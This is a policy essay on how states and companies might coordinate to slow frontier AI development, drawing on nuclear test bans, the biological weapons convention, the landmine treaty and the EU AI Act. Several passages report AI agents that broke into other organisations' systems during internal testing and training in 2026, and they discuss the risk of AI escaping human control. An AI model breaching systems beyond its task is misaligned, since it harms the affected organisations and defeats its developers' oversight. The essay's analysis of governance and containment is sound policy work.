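Better knowledge could change the calculation, depending on what governments learn. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that treaties can easily keep states from crossing a catastrophic threshold if they know exactly where it is and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this result, but uncertainty about the threshold's location usually makes co-ordination collapse, because each state can hope that its extra emissions are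 safe. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control. If Barrett's result carries over to AI, tests that locate this threshold would help an agreement more than better estimates of the damage.

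## When one state restrains itself first

The United States banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol set limits for other countries. It did so mainly for its own benefit, but a state can also restrain itself first in the hope that a rival will follow. In the 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons, Washington and Moscow each wanted the other to take the first serious risk, and neither did. A state takes much less risk if its first step is small.

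### How a first step invites a second

The American psychologist Charles Osgood described a method for one state to restrain itself first in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. The state publicly announces a limited act of restraint and invites its rival to respond with a step of its own. It then does what it announced, on schedule, in a way the rival can check. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state reverses course only far enough to cancel the rival's gain. Throughout, the state keeps enough force to defend itself.

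How much trust this requires depends on how quickly the state can see the response. Suppose a matched step is worth 6 points to the state, while an unmatched one costs it 2 points a month until it notices and reverses course. If it notices within a month, the step is worth trying when the probability *p* of a response satisfies

6p ≥ 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 25%.

If it takes four months to notice, the potential loss is 8 points and the required probability rises to 57%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Osgood wanted steps that were small and visible.

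### Kennedy's test pause

The best-known example began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government largely stopped jamming western broadcasts. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which he had refused the year before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

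In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these events as a test of the theory. The conditions were unusually favourable. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, the public feared fallout, and a draft treaty already existed. Kennedy also gave up little at first by pausing, since the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn.

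The choice of atmospheric tests probably mattered as much as the gesture. Instruments could detect these tests from far away, but not every underground one. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, which, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* puts it, "banned only what could be seen". Both powers continued testing underground for decades.

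The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already paused nuclear testing once, in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. The United States knew immediately but did not restart atmospheric tests until April 1962. A state that pauses therefore needs to be able to restart quickly, as well as to detect that a rival has resumed. When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban treaty, American military leaders supported it on the condition that the country maintain its weapons laboratories and stay ready to test.

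### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and the satellite pledge of 2022

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

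Both leaders had strong reasons to act. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and neither government wanted small, portable warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. American short-range weapons in Germany had also lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The case shows that unverified restraint can work quickly when both sides want to get rid of something. But neither side had to let the other count its warheads, so Washington never learned whether Russia had made all the cuts it promised. Outside analysts still estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads.

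The satellite case had a weaker result. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind, and invited other countries to promise the same. That December the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. More than 35 states had done so by 2024.

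Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. These are the only states besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, so nearly every government that followed Washington was promising not to do something it could not do anyway. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space. The pledge needed no inspectors, because anyone with a good radar can see the debris, and the United States gave up little by making it, since it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008. This made it easy for the United States to go first but did not give its rivals a reason to follow.

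### Biological weapons and the Soviet deception

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without making this conditional on any other state's response. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in war and thought the nuclear arsenal was enough to deter a biological attack. They also saw that germ weapons could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States had an interest in discrediting them.

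Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time until March 1971. That August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

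The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, ratified it and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made weapons under cover of civilian medical research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described work on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and factories that could produce agents by the tonne.

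Other governments had few ways to find out. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some western scientists believed them. Better evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A major violation had lasted for most of two decades, and outsiders learned its scale from defectors rather than through the treaty.

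Honest restraint was also hard to recognise. According to Alibek, he and his colleagues believed that the United States had kept a secret programme, even though Nixon had ended the American programme, and this belief helped to justify their own. Inspections might have reassured the Soviet scientists, but probably not the leaders who had decided to cheat.

The United States could still safely go without germ weapons despite the Soviet programme, because it did not need them and kept a nuclear force that the programme could not neutralise. A state that stopped developing its most capable AI would have no such fallback if AI became the decisive weapon.

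Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol to repair the convention. It would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying that it would not reliably catch cheats and would expose defence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection had some force, since a small laboratory can be used for medicine or war and can be cleaned quickly. The negotiations then collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The United States had been the first to renounce the weapons but later blocked the means of checking other states, which shows that early restraint does not guarantee later support for verification.

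### The company pauses of 2026

In AI, companies have so far been the first to restrain themselves. After disclosing their agents' break-ins in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

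Each company paused for repairs until it trusted its own safeguards again, and neither made restarting depend on what a competitor did. That is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it gives a rival no commitment to match. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed linking such decisions. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, that developer would pause, and the others would be told and would pause related work too. All would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. No such arrangement was in force in 2026.

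In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

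Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
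- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek co-ordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The last step has four levels for dealing with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

The commitment on evaluators comes closest to Osgood's method because it is public and limited, invites others to match it, and would be worth having even if nobody did. It could also make later promises easier to check. The evaluators' independence is less certain. The New Indian Express points out that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas the company would invite and contract these evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they write.

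Amodei's larger plan fits Osgood's method less well, because it combines an invitation to China with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models. Osgood did not expect a state to disarm before making an offer, so keeping existing controls would be consistent with his approach, but adding new pressure at the same time makes the offer harder to believe. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's description of China as a "grave danger". Kennedy's speech, by contrast, asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude towards the Soviet Union.

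### Whether anyone answered in kind

*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within days that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said his company would also adopt the evaluator scheme. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. OpenAI promised to match the one concrete step, but none of the three named a slower rate of progress, so their support for pacing did not commit them to slowing down.

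Some critics see the proposal as self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to moderate and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted similar timing in June, when an Anthropic report called for slower development a few days after the company had reportedly filed for a listing. A rule that freezes everyone's position favours the leader, but the leader also gives up the most by slowing down. Its motive is therefore hard to judge until it has made a sacrifice that its competitors have not.

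The American government's response was largely hostile. On 8 September, four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. His administration still pursued oversight through a voluntary accord with six firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates to implement it, CNA (2026) reports. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord extends a weaker form of outside scrutiny to more companies but does not limit the speed of development.

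The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the American appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the state-run Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Before the September summit, Chinese state media had already asked for third-party audits of American companies, as part of the demand that safety rules bind those companies too. Amodei's evaluators would partly meet that demand. Beijing did not acknowledge this, perhaps because the offer came from a company it distrusts and not from the US government.

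China has taken measures of its own against loss of control. Rules issued in May require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and regulators have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The May rules came before the American pauses, so they cannot have been a response to them.

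Two accounts report that Chinese officials discussed limits on releases with laboratories, but neither describes a pause in development. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), based on unnamed sources, describes meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access to Chinese models and the theft of Chinese technology, which are matters of national security and economic control. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article by Lee and Hedlin, makes the broader claim that China's cyberspace regulator and its economic planning agency sent officials to laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. This claim is plausible but unconfirmed, since the article gives no source for it.

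Some restrictions did follow. On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list and required exporters to register covered transfers immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the draft rules in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, and quote an analyst who thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. Anthropic similarly decided to keep its Mythos Preview model out of general release. Companies in both countries are now withholding some dangerous abilities from the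 public, but there is no good evidence that either side did so in response to the other.

### Why a company's pause differs from a state's

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to domestic competitors, but companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which is why Amodei wants a government waiver. A government can bind all its developers at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could now, with almost no preparation, require a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.

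The US government has shown that it can hold back AI releases. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. But it has kept its rules for these decisions secret. Beijing can hardly respond to restraint without knowing its terms, so publishing the rules might be a useful first move. The Center also suggests that the United States publish its research on controlling AI even if China does not, because a safer Chinese model would benefit Americans too. The United States would give up little by doing this alone, provided the research did not also make models more capable.

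A pause by the US government is also harder for China to dismiss than a pause by OpenAI, which it can treat as one company's problem. Unlike OpenAI, a president can promise that Google will stop and that Washington will relax a chip control in return, though a later president can withdraw both promises.

The leading state would have to know what its own companies were doing before it could risk a real slowdown. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Even OpenAI had no record of the June breach in Australia for weeks. A government that depends on companies' own accounts could announce a pause without knowing whether it had taken effect.

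It would also have to be able to tell whether China had responded, how close behind it was, and whether it had secretly resumed. Beijing might struggle to show this even if it wanted to. Lee and Hedlin write that oversight in China is divided among several agencies, some of which lack the necessary technical skill, and that many of the experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Satellites reveal little about what a data centre is doing, so in terms of verification a slowdown in training is closer to the biological weapons ban than to Kennedy's test pause.

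Limits on releases are easier to match, since anyone can check whether a company has published a model's weights or offers it to the public. But they would not cover unreleased models, including the internal ones that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

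## What other states can do without the two leading powers

States other than the United States and China do so little frontier AI development that stopping it would hardly slow global progress. They still have some influence over the companies that do most of the development. They can agree on rules among themselves and hope that the rules spread, set conditions for companies that sell in their markets, or withhold machines and materials that chipmakers need. Each approach should be judged by whether it would change a frontier developer's behavior.

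### The landmine ban

About 160 states have joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not. These mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict them through a UN weapons convention that worked by consensus, but by May 1996 they had agreed only on weak limits. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the states that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. They wrote the text in Oslo, under rules that let a two-thirds majority outvote the rest. The United States wanted changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, and did not sign when the others refused. The treaty took effect in March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it.

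The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Some non-members changed their conduct too. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 President Obama gave up producing them and limited their use to Korea. The treaty is not the only cause, since the United States had already placed a moratorium on exports in 1992. But the treaty forbids members to help anyone else use mines, so American officers planning an operation with most NATO allies had a practical reason to do without mines.

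Support for the ban on anti-personnel mines has weakened under the threat of war. Trump dropped Obama's limits on US use of mines in 2020. Biden restored them in 2022, but sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Russia has laid vast numbers of mines across Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given up mines while Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, kept them. In 2025 they gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and by February 2026 all five had left.

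The same problem would be worse with AI. By the earlier calculation, the total of the riskiest training would fall by only 5% if every state except the two leading powers halved its own. Let *n* be the cut that the United States and China make in response. The total reduction is then

R = (0.10 × 0.5) + 0.90n.

A 5.6% cut by the two leading powers would achieve as much as everything the treaty's members did themselves. A treaty without those powers is therefore worth having mainly for its influence on them. The landmine ban had some influence of this kind, but armies could use other weapons for much of what landmines did, while a government that sees frontier AI as decisive has no such substitute.

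### The International Criminal Court

Members of a treaty can also claim authority over citizens of states that reject it. In July 1998, 120 states voted to create the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Seven voted against, including the United States and China. The court began work in 2002, after 60 states had ratified its treaty, and now has about 125 members. It can prosecute a citizen of a non-member for a crime committed on a member's territory, so American soldiers could in principle face trial.

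The United States responded to the International Criminal Court with a 2002 law that restricted military aid to many of the court's members and let the president use "all means necessary" to free Americans in the court's custody. It also persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. In 2020 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, who was investigating possible American crimes in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September a new prosecutor set aside the American part of the investigation, citing limited resources, so it is hard to know how much the pressure had contributed.

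Trump renewed the sanctions in February 2025 and later extended them to judges. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that he could barely use a bank card. The Associated Press reported that the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email, but Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

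The International Criminal Court has survived American sanctions, and its warrants have had some effect on leaders whose states never joined. Vladimir Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member of the court, in 2023, but a year later he visited Mongolia, also a member, and was not arrested. Neither he nor the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ended a war because of a warrant. An AI agency that investigated American developers without Washington's consent could expect similar sanctions, and its staff would probably also depend on American software and payment services.

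### The test ban that needs 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes the opposite approach to the landmine ban. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had left out. It takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power plants or research reactors. India objected to being on the list and blocked consensus at the negotiations in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three.

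Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, although nearly 180 states have ratified it. It takes effect only if 44 listed states all ratify it, so any one of them can block it for everyone. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

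The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it is not yet in force. Its members built a monitoring network of more than 300 stations, which recorded all six North Korean tests, and no other state openly tested a nuclear weapon in the quarter-century after 1998. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

A participation clause should therefore suit the task. States that removed their own mines had no reason to wait for Russia, because their fields became safer whatever Russia did. A cap on frontier training makes little sense for its members unless both leading powers accept it. Other states can build systems for incident reporting and shared testing first and offer them to the leading powers later, much as with the monitoring stations.

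### A binding AI convention with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding framework convention on AI in May 2024. The treaty covers the whole life of an AI system and is open to states outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign that September, as Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* records.

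The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan have signed without ratifying, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The low threshold protects the convention from being kept out of force, as the test ban has been.

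The convention's terms would change little for frontier developers. States must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. National defence is outside its scope, states may exempt activities that protect national security, and research and development are mostly exempt until a system is available for use. The OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were running in internal tests and training, which the convention barely covers.

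### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration

The incidents of that summer led to a more specific appeal. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks three groups to act:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
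- Governments and regional organisations should co-ordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses thresholds of capability.

The official text at launch names 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts vary, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries. Nine more joined soon afterwards, but the United States and China did not, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident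 reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

The call describes testing as "mandatory" but does not commit signatories to requiring it by law, and it asks governments only to "explore" an institution. Its value depends on the follow-up. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October and agreed that experts should study ways to make AI safer, including possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start with a trial of incident reporting that would include near misses, which aviation authorities also study.

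A trial of this kind needs information from the two leading powers' companies, but not the powers' permission. France approached the companies directly, and on 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Only six states signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), but so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

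*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The article notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar objection to the declaration Canada joined. He agreed with everything in it but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

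Signatories to the Paris declaration promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the main national authority is American, so in practice the promise may be only as strict as the US government chooses to make it. The declaration still shows that middle powers can get American developers to sign something their own government will not. Publishing test results in a common format would be a small but real change in what those developers do.

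### The UN panel and the idea of a framework convention

The UN has so far concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises research but may not prescribe policy and does not deal with military AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline. In September it issued a brief on the loss of human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the brief and the Finnish-Norwegian call, and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the panel, according to WAM (2026).

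A panel like this could help with one of the main obstacles to agreement, which is uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe. Barrett found that states can co-ordinate to avoid a catastrophe fairly easily if they know where the threshold lies. But the laboratories hold the best evidence about dangerous capabilities, and they can decide what to share.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, The Irish Times reports. Under such a convention, states first agree on broad aims and a permanent forum, then negotiate detailed protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for this kind of treaty on the grounds that some risks cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens alone, and that markets and national policies alone will not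 spread the benefits of AI fairly.

This approach leaves the rules for later, which partly answers the American complaint that nobody can write good rules for a technology they do not understand. Its record is mixed. A general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, while the climate convention of 1992 led to Kyoto. A vague treaty also does not guarantee that the largest power will stay, since the United States included the climate convention in its withdrawals of January 2026.

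Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an international board for technological stability, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for a body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate models from outside networks during early tests. This might have prevented the June breach in Australia, but an agent that researches public information on the web needs a connection to do its task.

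### What China offers

China has made its own multilateral proposals since October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which it launched in 2026. These proposals appeal to governments that want access to AI at least as much as they want protection from its risks.

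Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based" framework. This does not amount to support for strict controls, because consensus would let China or any other state block a rule it disliked. The landmine campaigners left a consensus forum for that reason. In the same speech, Fu attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, meaning Pax Silica.

China did not join the Finnish-Norwegian call, even though the proposed UN institution resembles what China says it wants. It may have objected to the demand that independent evaluators get real access to models. Middle powers could test this by inviting China to join the incident-reporting trial, which has much lighter requirements. They could also ask the new organisation to require tests of its members' most capable models, since a rule that binds Alibaba or DeepSeek would be its first useful achievement for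 AI safety.

### How European law reaches foreign developers

A developer can ignore a declaration, but it must follow the laws of any market where it wants to sell. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's power to set global rules through its market the "Brussels effect", and she developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The EU has this power when its market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, and the people those rules protect cannot easily move. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. For example, Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023 after the EU required a common one.

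The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

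A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a developer has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cyber security breach. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Australian breach before emailing the agency concerned.

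The reach of the Brussels effect depends on how much a rule would cost developers. Suppose a developer makes an annual profit of 20 points in Europe. For each rule, it can comply everywhere, comply only in Europe, or leave the European market.

| European rule | Comply everywhere | Treat Europe separately | Leave Europe | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | 1 | 3 | 20 | Comply everywhere |
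| Test models before release | 4 | 6 | 20 | Comply everywhere |
| Wait six months before release | 40 | 8 | 20 | Delay only in Europe |
| Do not train above a set capability | 60 | Not possible | 20 | Leave Europe |

The costs are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A developer trains a model once for all its customers, so a test for Europe also protects people elsewhere. However, a developer can easily confine a delay to Europe. Apple held back its AI features there until 2025, and Meta withheld some of its models in 2024, though both companies blamed rules other than the AI Act. No market can make a developer accept a limit that would cost more than the market is worth. The EU could put more of developers' revenue at stake by acting with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Together, the six economies are roughly as large as the American one.

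The law also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is the stage where the recent incidents happened. A model that a company uses only internally may never count as being on the market. The code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout development, but only for models they intend to sell. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, nevertheless said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA. This seems too confident, given how uncertain the Act's coverage of internal models is.

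Chinese developers are harder for other states to regulate. Many publish their models' weights, which a European company can download even if the developer has no office or customers in Europe. Regulators could still act against European firms that offer such a model as a service, but they could not control copies on private computers.

It is too early to say how much the Commission's new powers have changed developers' behaviour. The leading American developers had published safety policies before the duties began, so they would have done some of what the law requires anyway. The law more clearly added reporting deadlines and the Commission's right to see unpublished documents and test models. Other countries have also imitated the law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on the largest models and requires big foreign providers to appoint a local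 representative.

### Delays and American pressure

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed part of the AI Act. It moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for frontier models, so the delay matters less for catastrophic risks than the headlines suggested.

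The American government had pressed for weaker rules, and its diplomats objected to the code of practice while officials were still drafting it. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped shape the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. The threat and the ban were mainly about digital taxes and social media, but any official who enforces the AI Act against an American company will know about them.

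In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so the EU might well have postponed the rules without any American threat. A decision not to fine an American developer for a clear violation would be a stronger sign of American influence, but outsiders might never learn of such a decision.

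### Withholding chips and machines

Middle powers also supply things that frontier developers cannot do without. These include Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory chips and ASML's lithography machines. ASML's machines depend on German mirrors and lasers, and on light-sensitive chemicals that come mostly from Japan. In principle, these suppliers could refuse to serve any developer that does not accept independent tests.

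In practice the tool is slow and badly targeted. ASML sells to chipmakers, not to OpenAI, so refusing to supply TSMC would hurt all of TSMC's customers, including careful developers. It would also affect only future capacity, because existing machines and data centres would keep working. A coalition could instead ask TSMC to stop making chips for a particular buyer, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and is very unlikely to agree. ASML is also exposed to American pressure, because it makes an essential part of its light source in California.

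Recent cases suggest that countries under such pressure find substitutes or retaliate quickly. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. Korean manufacturers found other suppliers and developed some of their own, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

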